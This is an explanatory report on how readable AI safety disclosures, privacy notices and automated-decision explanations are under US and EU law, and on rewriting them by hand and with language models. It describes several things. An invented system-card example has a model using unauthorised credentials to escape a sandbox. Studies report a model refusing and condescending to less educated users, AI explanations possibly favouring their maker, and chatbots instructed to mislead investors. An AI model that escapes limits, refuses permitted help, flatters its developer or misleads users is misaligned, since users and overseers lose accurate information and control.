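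SB 53 requires plain wording in one place. Anyone who reports a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). But these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so citizens cannot ask to see them. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents.

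According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state attorney general enforces SB 53. The attorney general can act against a developer that publishes nothing, fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but a truthful report that few people can read does not violate the law. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It does not appear to add a readability standard.

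The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks for even less public disclosure from developers. Companies that sign agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information, and the code sets no test for whether the public can understand what remains.

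Article 50 of the AI Act deals with much shorter texts. Providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written articles. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that a notice is clear only if the people concerned can notice it, understand it easily and access it. This includes children and people with disabilities where they are likely to be in the audience. A sentence buried in the terms of use does not count. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone can complain to them.

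This is in effect a duty to be understood, although the guidelines do not mention adults who read poorly and require no tests. Under an exception described in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to an average person who is "reasonably well-informed, circumspect, and observant". Someone who reads slowly and has never used a chatbot may miss what that average person would notice, though the Commission wants authorities to interpret the exception narrowly.

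Article 12 of the GDPR sets the most general standard. When a company tells people how it uses their data, it must do so in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a text is intelligible if an average member of its intended audience would understand it. They suggested readability tests and user panels for companies unsure whether their text meets this standard, but did not require them.

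The standard is demanding if taken literally. The average adult in the OECD's survey cannot reliably use dense text, so a typical chatbot privacy policy would probably fail. But a text written for the average reader could still be too hard for adults with low literacy, so the standard would leave many people out even if every company met it.

Regulators have enforced Article 12 mainly where the fault was easy to prove. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined TikTok €750,000 for giving Dutch children its privacy statement only in English. Difficult prose is harder to prove as a fault, because a company can always argue that its audience copes with long sentences. Tao and colleagues found that AI companies' policies scored at a university reading level, which suggests that Article 12 has not made them easy to read, though not all of them were written for European users.

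Article 12 of the GDPR also allows companies to add standardised icons to their notices and lets the Commission decide on a set. The Commission does not appear to have done so in the eight years since the GDPR took effect, although it has proposed "AI-generated" icons under Article 50 of the AI Act (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026). *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a wider package that includes changes to the GDPR, but the part that the EU adopted in July 2026 amends only the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, leaving Article 12 unchanged.

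### Explanations for the person affected

People have more specific rights when software decides something about them. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

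That ruling concerns decisions that software makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act extends the idea to decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, unless other EU law already provides the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. By that standard, a letter in short, familiar words could still fail if it didn't say which data the system had used.

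Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. It formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the omnibus that deals with AI, postponed only the main rules for high-risk systems. But the rule that classifies systems for hiring, credit and benefits as high-risk is among those postponed, and will not apply until 2 December 2027. The regulation also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Someone denied benefits with the help of today's software may therefore have to wait more than three years for this right.

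Under Article 86, people also have to ask for an explanation to get one. The separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in their case has been postponed, so until it applies, many people will not know there is anything to ask about. Even after that, people who find official letters easy will be better able to use a right that starts with a written request.

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, delayed it, and in 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower law on automated decisions. From January 2027, a company that uses automated decision software in a decision that goes against someone, such as one about a job or a loan, must send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, even if they don't request one. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. The attorney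 general enforces the law, so that office, rather than the people who receive the descriptions, will have to argue that a description was not in plain language.

American courts have sometimes been stricter about government benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing in person before it stopped their payments. The Court reasoned that written submissions were unrealistic for most recipients, because they "lack the educational attainment necessary to write effectively". In *David v. Heckler* (1984), a federal judge found that letters to older people about their Medicare claims were so hard to understand that they violated the constitutional right to due process. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), an appeals court upheld an order against Idaho, which had used a formula to set disabled people's care budgets and cut some of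 those budgets without adequately explaining why.

These cases come closer to protecting weak readers than any of the AI laws, because the judges considered what recipients could do with a letter. But they apply only to government, and only after someone has understood enough to find a lawyer.

### Instructions for the deployer

An official who has to explain a decision depends on what the software's provider has told the office. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions for high-risk systems that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the instructions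 should help deployers choose the right system and use it correctly.

The practical meaning of "comprehensible" is still unsettled. The EU planned to rely on technical standards, and companies that followed them would be presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU postponed Article 13.

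The omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. The article originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the new version, which has applied since late July 2026, requires organisations only to "support the development" of AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies.

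Article 4 never covered the public or reading ability. Its weakening could still affect people who read poorly, because they are more likely to rely on staff to explain a decision. A council can now comply by sending its benefits officers on a short course, without checking whether they can tell a claimant what the software did.

### Documents for regulators, and audits

Some documents are not meant for the public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must keep technical documentation of their models for at least 10 years. They give it to the AI Office on request and have 14 days to supply what other developers need to build on the model. The code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it. These documents can reasonably be dense, since regulators can employ specialists and ask questions.

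The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can read the whole framework, examine the evidence behind it and reach a conclusion, which would give the public something much shorter to read than a system card. How much this helps people who read poorly depends on the form of the conclusion and on whether they hear about it.

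Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Most adults could read that verdict, but many might misunderstand it, because a positive opinion means that the platform met its legal duties, not that it is safe to use. Similarly, an auditor can approve the accounts of a company that is about to fail, and an AI developer could pass an audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

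Audits will not make disclosures easier to read unless the law requires auditors to check readability. An auditor compares what a developer did with what the law and the developer's own framework require. If neither requires that readers understand the summary, the auditor has no standard for judging whether they do.

### Whether plain-language laws have helped readers

The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires US federal agencies to write clearly and concisely for the intended audience in letters, forms, notices and instructions that people need to get a benefit, pay tax or comply with a rule. It does not cover regulations, state agencies or companies. It also bars courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied, so someone who receives an incomprehensible letter cannot sue under the Act.

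Agencies have to publish a compliance report each year. The reports typically list the staff who took a writing course and the documents the agency revised, but seldom include results from readers. The Center for Plain Language, an American nonprofit, grades agencies on their compliance and on samples of their writing. Its graders are specialists, so the grades do not show whether a person with low literacy could use the documents.

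Insurance law offers a firmer test. Since the late 1970s many American states have required consumer policies to reach a minimum score on the Flesch reading ease formula, which uses the same features as the Flesch-Kincaid grade but gives higher scores to easier texts:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

The state insurance commissioners' model law sets a minimum Flesch reading ease score of 40. The insurer calculates the score, one of its officers certifies it, and the state can reject a policy that falls short. This rule is easy to enforce but not very demanding. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.73 syllables per word just passes, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 12.6, about the end of high school. When calculating the score, insurers may also leave out medical terms, words the policy defines and wording that other laws require, although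 these are often the hardest parts.

Even so, some AI disclosures would fail the rule. In the summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the paragraph on alignment scores 23 and the one on cybersecurity scores 32. The two paragraphs from the company's Transparency Hub would pass. The one on alignment risk scores 42 and the one on making up facts scores 61. Replacing the two dashes in the card's alignment paragraph with full stops would raise its score only to 33, so the company would also have to change some of the words.

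It is hard to say whether policyholders gained from these laws, because no study seems to have compared what they understood before and after a state introduced a score. In a Canadian experiment on other kinds of contract, such as leases and loans, Michael Masson and Mary Anne Waldron (1994) found that simpler words and sentences improved understanding. But people still understood fairly little, partly because the law behind the contracts contradicted their beliefs about it.

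Readable policies have not made it easy to shop around, either. Daniel Schwarcz, an American law professor, compared home insurance policies in *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies* (2011) and found that some companies covered much less than others, and that buyers had almost no way to find this out. A readability score applies to one document at a time, so it doesn't help a buyer notice that a competitor's policy covers more. The insurance laws have probably removed some of the worst prose, but they are weak evidence that a minimum score would let the public judge AI companies.

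### Leaving things out or putting everything in

A company or public body can meet a readability standard by removing information. A letter that reads, "We turned down your claim. You did not meet the rules," uses only one-syllable words and scores 117 on the reading ease formula, far above the insurance minimum. The claimant learns nothing from it that would help her appeal. A notice under Article 50 that emotion recognition software is running can be nearly as uninformative, because the Commission does not require the deployer to give the purpose.

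A law that requires only publication encourages long disclosures. Under SB 53, a developer has good legal reasons to add detail, because leaving something out might break the law but adding 50 pages cannot. Campaigners for transparency can reasonably prefer this, since experts cannot find a problem in a paragraph that a company has cut for simplicity. But the extra detail is of little use to someone who needs to act on the text herself.

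Plain wording and checkable detail conflict less in a letter to one person than in a report about a model. A benefits office could write, "Our records show that you earned $2,100 in May. If this is wrong, you can appeal by 4 June." The claimant can easily read this and check the figure. A law can require both qualities by listing the facts that a letter must contain and requiring evidence that recipients understand them, as European law does for medicine leaflets. No short list would satisfy every reader of a system card, because an auditor and a parent need different facts.

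#### Layered disclosure

The usual compromise is to publish a short text for everyone, with links to longer ones for those who want more. The European data protection authorities recommended this for privacy notices in their 2018 guidelines. They wanted the short text to cover who is using the data and why, what rights people have, and which uses would affect them most or surprise them. SB 53 and the EU code similarly provide for summaries of longer assessments for AI models.

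Layered notices can hide information. In 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million, partly because the company had spread information about its use of personal data over several documents. Users sometimes needed five or six steps to reach it. Few people would have found every page, even if each was easier to read than a single long policy.

A more basic difficulty is that whoever writes the top layer chooses what goes into it. A strong reader who doubts the choice can open the full report, but someone who cannot use dense text has only the top layer. If a developer's summary mentions only near its end that the risk rating has risen, that reader may never learn of the change. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might apply to a summary that left out the change altogether, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

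The law also has to settle what happens when the layers of a disclosure conflict. When companies in the EU sell shares to the public, they must usually publish a long prospectus with a summary. Investors cannot sue over the summary alone unless it is misleading when read together with the rest of the prospectus, or leaves out key information. This spares companies from having to fit every qualification into a few pages. A similar rule for AI could excuse a developer for a reassuring sentence on page 1 of a system card because of a warning on page 180, even for people who could never have read that far.

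Layering does not help someone who cannot use even the short text. The GDPR allows, but does not require, a company to explain its use of data aloud when a person asks.

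## Rewriting the text, by hand and with AI

Plain language means wording, structure and design that let the intended readers find, understand and use what they need. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* describes the US government's guidelines, which recommend simple words, short sentences, the active voice and a focus on what readers want to know. That focus is the easiest part to neglect, because a developer can shorten every sentence in a system card and still omit the information a reader wants.

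### The steps of a rewrite

The same method works for a letter, a privacy policy or the summary of a system card.

1. Choose one reader and one decision. If a shop owner and a parent both need the information, write two texts.
2. Put the answer first. Engineers usually report the method, then the result, then the conclusion, so a slow reader has to get through most of the text before reaching the part she can use. A letter refusing a benefit should open with the refusal and the deadline for an appeal.
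3. Cut, replace or define each technical term. Cut it if the decision doesn't depend on it, and replace it if an everyday word means the same thing. Define it if the reader will meet it again elsewhere, as she probably will with "jailbreak".
4. Shorten the sentences, but keep the connecting words.
5. Add headings that match readers' questions. "Can it see my emails?" is easier to find than "Data access".
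6. Ask the expert who wrote the original to check the facts, then test the draft on people like the intended reader and revise it.

### A worked example

Here is an invented finding in the style of a system card:

> In 6 of 400 agentic evaluations, the model circumvented sandbox restrictions by using credentials that it had not been authorised to access, although we did not observe this behaviour after implementing additional mitigations. We therefore judge the residual risk in deployment to be low, although our evaluations may not have elicited the full range of the model's capabilities.

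An agentic evaluation tests a model while it carries out a task of many steps by itself. A sandbox is a sealed-off computer system, and credentials are passwords, keys and other proofs of identity. Suppose the reader owns a small firm and is deciding whether to give the model access to the firm's accounts. A careful rewrite might be:

> We think there is a low risk that this model will get around its limits when people use it. In 6 of 400 tests, it used passwords without permission to get around the limits we had set. We then added safeguards and did not see it happen again. But our tests may not show everything the model can do.

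A writer in more of a hurry might produce this:

> In a few tests, the model broke the rules. We fixed this, and the risk is now low.

The grades come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, with numbers counted as if read aloud.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 | 2 | 112 | 18.5 | Nothing |
| Careful | 59 | 4 | 78 | 5.8 | That the model was working by itself in a sandbox, and that "credentials" covers more than passwords |
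| Hurried | 18 | 2 | 19 | 0.4 | The number of tests, the passwords, the warning about the tests, and the fact that "low" is the developer's own judgement |

The careful version is one word longer than the original, so its lower reading grade is not due to brevity. The firm's owner can probably decide without the details it omits, but an auditor could not. The hurried version has the best score but is the only one that misleads, because it presents the behaviour as fixed when the developer reported only that it had not seen it again.

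Neither rewrite gives the number of tests the developer ran after adding the safeguards, because the original omits it. If the model were still misbehaving at the old rate of 1.5%, there would be about a 47% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 50 more tests. A good editor would notice the gap and ask the engineers for the number, which would improve the original too.

### Easy Read

Easy Read is a format for people with learning disabilities. The writer uses large type and very short sentences, each with one idea and usually a picture beside it. People with learning disabilities check the draft. In Easy Read, the finding above might begin: "This AI is a computer program. Sometimes it used passwords. It did not ask first."

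Plain language is for a much wider audience than Easy Read. A warehouse worker who reads slowly might find an Easy Read leaflet patronising, and it might leave out details he needs for an appeal. But many people with learning disabilities could not use the careful version above without help. Easy Read takes up so much space that its writer has to leave out far more, so choosing the right facts is even more important. It also has less research behind it than its wide use suggests, and a 2016 review by Rebekah Sutherland and Tom Isherwood found mixed evidence that it improves understanding.

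### Whether rewriting helps

Lowering the reading grade may achieve nothing by itself. In *The Readability Study*, Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 2,235 Australian adults one of four versions of the same information about back and knee pain, written at grades 8, 10, 12 and 14. The team lowered the grade by using shorter words and sentences, and kept the content, length and tone the same. Readers of the four versions averaged 9.0, 9.1, 8.9 and 9.1 out of 14 on a test of what they had learned, and found the versions about equally easy to read.

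The easier versions did not help weak readers either. About 28% of the participants had low health literacy, judged by how well they understood a medicine label. They scored about two points below the strongest group, and the gap did not shrink when the text was written at a lower grade level. The participants came from an online panel and most had no personal reason to care about sciatica, so patients might have gained more. The team also did not test any text below grade 8.

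Larger changes to a text have done better. As Mac and colleagues acknowledge, several earlier trials found that simplified consent forms and similar documents improved understanding, but in many of those trials the researchers had also cut material, reorganised it or added pictures. A single edit can help a lot if it removes the exact obstacle. In *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, a randomised trial with 60 patients, those who saw medical abbreviations understood 62% of them, while those who saw the full terms understood 95%. Even good readers cannot work out an unfamiliar abbreviation. A system card that refers to "CBRN" risks has the same problem, and writing "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" instead would fix most of it.

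Simpler contracts helped readers in Masson and Waldron's Canadian experiment, and strong readers benefit too. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson reported in 2023 that even American lawyers understood and remembered contracts better when the English was simpler.

It is harder to establish whether weak readers gain as much as strong ones, because researchers often don't report results for the two groups separately. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a systematic review, found this omission in most of the studies that had measured health literacy. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* describes one of a few exceptions, a study of men who used a guide to decisions about prostate cancer. Knowledge rose by 2.05 points out of 10 among those with inadequate literacy and by 1.27 among the others. But the study compared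 the same men before and after, and those who know least at the start have the most room to improve. A 2015 trial of consent forms, which Mac and colleagues cite, found that simplification helped regardless of health literacy.

The best guess is that a thorough rewrite helps weak readers about as much as strong ones. It would then be worth doing, but it would not change the gap between them. For example, if a rewrite raised the share who understood a letter from 40% to 60% among weak readers and from 70% to 90% among strong ones, four in ten weak readers would still need another kind of help.

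### Simplification by language models

Rewriting a document by hand takes hours or days, while a language model can rewrite any document a reader chooses in seconds. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google report the largest experiment on whether this helps. They built a system from several Gemini models. One simplified short passages, a second rated how easy the result was to read, and a third broke the original into separate claims and checked whether the simplified version kept each one. A fourth used these scores to improve the instructions for simplifying over 824 rounds.

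The team then randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original passages, simplified ones or both. The 31 passages came from six fields, and nobody read about a field they had studied. Each passage had two multiple-choice questions. People who saw the original got 44.3% of the answers right, and those who saw the simplified version got 48.2%.

| Field | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
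|---|---|
| Medical research | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |
| All six fields | 3.9 |

Each question had five options, so someone with no idea would be right a fifth of the time. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, then

share who knew = (share correct − 0.2) ÷ 0.8,

which rises from about 30% to 35%. This is a real gain, and much the same gain appeared when people had to answer from memory. But about two-thirds of the answers remained unknown. Participants were paid and had some reason to hurry, which probably lowered all the scores.

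The experiment is weak evidence about people with low literacy. Only about 3% of participants either had not finished high school or declined to give their education, and two-thirds said they were extremely confident in understanding complex written English. The passages were also short, because a pilot had shown that long texts tested people's ability to search rather than their comprehension. But searching is a large part of using a 246-page system card.

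Simplification also made people more confident, including in biology and in literature and philosophy, where the team did not highlight any gain in correct answers. A reader who feels surer without understanding more may be less likely to ask for help.

#### Compared with a human writer

Guidroz and colleagues compared AI rewrites with difficult originals. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, which compared AI summaries with plain-language summaries written by people. A language model wrote six summaries of each of 50 medical abstracts, following different instructions for each. The 150 participants generally rated the AI and human summaries about equally, although the AI summaries written with instructions to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity. Readability formulas scored the AI summaries as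 easier, but people who read the human summaries answered more questions correctly.

By contrast, the communication researcher David Markowitz found that summaries by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, were easier for the public to understand than human ones, according to Neuroscience News. The quality of the human summaries probably explains part of the difference. An AI rewrite is probably better than leaving a dense text alone, but it may be worse than one by a writer who knows the readers.

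Models have not reliably written at the reading level they were asked for. *RepQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on common health questions and found that most missed the requested level. Training a model to write more simply improved its scores but often made its answers less accurate. In *Not too long do read* (2025), every model's very short summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than the original abstracts. Newer models may follow such instructions better, and an agency can easily check the result before sending it out.

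In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with a scientific or technical background preferred the AI version for understanding in 73 of 92 comparisons. Experts then had to edit the AI texts, partly because the model had replaced exact terms with vague ones. Lay readers could not have noticed the lost precision, because they wouldn't have known what the exact terms meant.

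### Answering the reader's own questions

A simpler text can still leave out what its readers want to know. .txtlab's *What Experts Say vs. What People Hear* (2026), which announces a research project at McGill University, gives the example of a patient going home after a stroke. The doctor's instructions may clearly cover medicines and warning signs, while the patient wants to know whether he will be able to go back to work. The project has no results yet, but another team has measured the problem.

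*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected the questions that 50 people without medical training had about medical research. Summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote for a general reader covered about 43% of these questions, and summaries written with a profile of the reader covered 56%. But with the profile, the model also added more explanations of its own, and the share of these that an automated check could confirm in the medical literature fell from 64% to 51%. The unconfirmed explanations may still be correct, but weak readers would have difficulty judging whether they are.

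The same people first read three summaries by experts. For three other pieces of research, they asked a chatbot questions, and it wrote each of them a personal summary. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83. Scores went up for 27 people and down for 13. Since the expert summaries always came first, practice may account for some of the improvement. The team found no sign that education or health literacy affected the gain, but it could easily have missed a difference with a sample of 50, and these volunteers probably had better health literacy than the general public.

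#### An assistant for privacy policies

*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) describes PRISMe, a browser extension that uses a large language model to explain privacy policies. It rates the policy of the website the user is visiting, shows the main concerns on a dashboard and answers questions in a chat. Users can ask for more or less detail and for simpler language. The 22 people who tried it liked the overviews and the chance to go deeper, but some worried that the model might make things up.

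Their worry was justified, because the researchers found eight kinds of problem in the chat answers, including invented content, euphemisms and generic replies. They rebuilt the chat so that it looked up relevant passages in the policy and based its answers on them. When they put the users' questions to it again, the invented content disappeared. For some questions that went beyond the policy, the new version replied that the text did not provide enough context. This is often the right answer for oversight, because a user who learns that a policy doesn't address her question can complain about the omission.

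The study was mainly about how people used the tool, so it cannot show how much better they understood the policies. Freiberger and colleagues cite an earlier assistant by Sun and colleagues that improved comprehension.

Chatbot users must also know what to ask and be able to read the reply. According to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, small investors rarely use AI to summarise company filings, although it could help them. A professor there suggests that some struggle to write effective requests and others doubt that the answers are accurate. People with low literacy may face both problems, and voice assistants would remove only some of the reading and writing.

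### When easier text changes decisions

*How AI-generated plain English changes investor interest in mutual funds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Zihan Gong and Sebastian Müller of the Technical University of Munich tested AI summaries on people choosing investments. They used GPT-4 to cut the official summaries of 60 funds to about 300 words. In the main experiment, in December 2025, 314 people read one version in everyday language and one that kept the professional terms. The two versions had the same length and structure, so only the wording differed.

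Participants rated the everyday version about 11% higher for accessibility and were 10% more likely to say they would invest. Financial literacy made no difference to either result. Participants were not tested on what they had understood, and ratings are a poor substitute for a test. Chan and colleagues found almost no relation between how highly people rated a summary and how well they answered questions about it.

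The greater willingness to invest could mean that people understood the funds better, or only that they felt more comfortable. A clear summary of a bad fund should put people off. A plainer safety summary could similarly make people more willing to use an AI company's model, regardless of its content. A test of such a summary should therefore include bad news and measure whether readers become more cautious.

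Summaries can also help people hold a company to account. In a field experiment described in *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI Summarized Disclosures*, AI summaries of companies' disclosures drew more questions from less experienced investors, and managers gave longer, more detailed answers. A consultation on AI could offer similar summaries and record who asks questions.

### Summaries that claim more than the source

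The hurried rewrite above turned "we did not observe this" into "we fixed this". Language models have often made similar changes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they came from. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general
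- changing the past tense to the present, so that what happened in a study becomes what happens
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

In a system card, the change of tense would turn "the model did not leak private data in our tests" into "the model does not leak private data". Few readers would notice, but the second sentence is a promise that no test could support.

The tendency to broaden conclusions varied widely between models. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 did so in around 70% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Experts who summarised medical articles for a journal stayed close to their sources, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Setting them to give their least random output reduced it, but ordinary chatbot users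 can seldom change that setting.

A broader claim can still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified it. The newest models they tested date from March 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from late 2026. There is some evidence that later models have the same tendency. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad, unquantified claims more highly than lay people and scientists did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science. However, that experiment tested the models' judgements of sentences rather than their summaries.

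*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that people asked to pick the better summary may choose the smoother one even when it leaves out important content. Anyone choosing a model to explain disclosures should therefore check separately for missing facts and lost caveats.

### Worse answers for some users

A chatbot could widen the gap between readers if it gave poorer answers to people with less education. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested for this in three models of the time: GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B. They asked each model 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, adding a short biography of the supposed user. Some biographies described highly educated native speakers of English, and others described people with little schooling or weak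 English.

On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user seemed less educated or was not a native speaker. Accuracy fell most when both were true. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

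These figures may not hold for current chatbots. The models are more than two years old, and most of the biographies were invented, some close to caricature. Few people tell a chatbot their life story, but their spelling and vocabulary may reveal much the same things, and some services now remember details about their users. In the more recent tests by Chan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did not add biased remarks about social groups when given a profile of the reader, though some smaller models occasionally did. Those tests did not cover refusals. A developer could check its current model by asking the same questions about a system card in polished English, in misspelled English and in a second language, then comparing the answers.

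### A developer's model explaining its own developer

Someone who wants to understand Anthropic's system card may well ask Claude, and a ChatGPT user with a question about OpenAI's safety framework will probably ask ChatGPT. In each case, the company that wrote the disclosure also trained the model that explains it. The company chose the training material and decided which answers to reward, and either choice could make the explanation more favorable to the company than the document is, without anyone telling the model to flatter its maker. The explanation could mislead even if every sentence in it were true, for example by giving the current risk rating without mentioning that it has risen.

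In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two invented funds, one of which always paid out more after fees. Some could talk to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one.

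In another version of the experiment, participants were told that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in their decision, and it still influenced them about as much. Human advisers with a similar incentive had a smaller effect. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to mislead, and is not evidence that any AI company has given such instructions. But it does suggest that a line such as "this assistant was made by the company it is describing" would be a weak safeguard.

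Researchers could test for favouritism by having two companies' models explain both companies' system cards and counting the important pieces of bad news each explanation leaves out. Suppose the results were:

| | Company A's card | Company B's card |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 6 omissions | 3 omissions |
| Company B's model | 4 omissions | 4 omissions |

A's model leaves out three more items from its own company's card than from B's, while B's model leaves out the same number from each. A's card might be harder to summarise, but the difference between the models suggests that at least one of them is biased towards its maker. Three omissions could easily be chance, so a real test would need many cards and repeated questions.

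#### Possible checks

A second model from a different company can check the explanation against the source. It will do this better with specific questions than with a general request to find mistakes. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions on certainty, such as whether a summary omits words like "may" or presents a tentative claim as definite. The hurried rewrite would fail on both counts. However, the second model may have the same tendency to make broad claims as the first, and its maker may be a competitor with reason to be harsh. The second model also cannot restore bad news that the developer left out of the card.

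Links to the source passage make invented claims easier to catch, but they mostly help journalists and other strong readers. People who needed the explanation will struggle to read the source, so they benefit only if others check it and report what they find. Accurate links also don't prevent one-sided explanations, since a model can include only the reassuring parts of the source and link to each one.

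Human review works best on a text that stays the same. If a developer publishes one plain summary, an outside expert can check it against the full card and a group of weak readers can test it before anyone relies on it. No one can review millions of chat answers this way, though an auditor could regularly put a fixed set of questions to the chatbot and publish the errors. One wrong sentence explaining a benefits letter can cost someone their income, so the office should write and check that explanation itself and leave only follow-up questions to the chatbot. The same page should give a telephone number for a human adviser.

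## Stating risks and uncertainty in numbers people can use

A reader can follow every sentence of a plain-language disclosure and still misread its numbers. Most research on preventing this comes from medicine, where patients have to weigh the chance that a treatment will help against the chance of a side effect. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports results from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that found 316 articles, published up to 2020, on ways of communicating health probabilities to the public. The team rated the evidence for each conclusion as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient, and the evidence for several popular pieces of advice did not get a high rating.

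### Counts, percentages and "1 in X"

A developer can report the same failure rate as 5%, 5 in 100 or 1 in 20. "1 in 20" tends to make the risk seem largest. Ancker and colleagues found this effect in 16 of 22 results and rated the evidence strong. The format also makes risks harder to compare, because a bigger second number means a smaller risk, so 1 in 14 is worse than 1 in 100. *From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 experiment on doctor-patient communication, found that people who saw "1 in X" overestimated small probabilities by about 13 points and underestimated large ones by about 14.

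The choice between counts and percentages matters less than many guides suggest. Reviews only partly support the claim in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article about the risk of broken bones, that counts out of 100 are "consistently easier" to understand than percentages. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that counts make it easier to calculate a difference between two risks. But in a large study by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, people answered questions about a table of drug results better when it used percentages. A writer can reasonably choose either format but should then use it throughout.

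Risks are easier to compare when they are stated out of the same total. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes an experiment in which national samples of 513 Americans and 534 Germans read about an invented drug that halved the risk of dying from a heart attack. In one version, 80 of the 800 people who did not take the drug died, compared with 5 of the 100 who did. The benefit was overestimated by 71% of the less numerate half of the sample and 25% of the other half. Many had apparently compared 80 deaths with 5 and overlooked the size of the groups. When the groups were the same size, 56% of the less numerate half and 6% of the others still got the answer wrong, so matching totals helps but is not enough for everyone.

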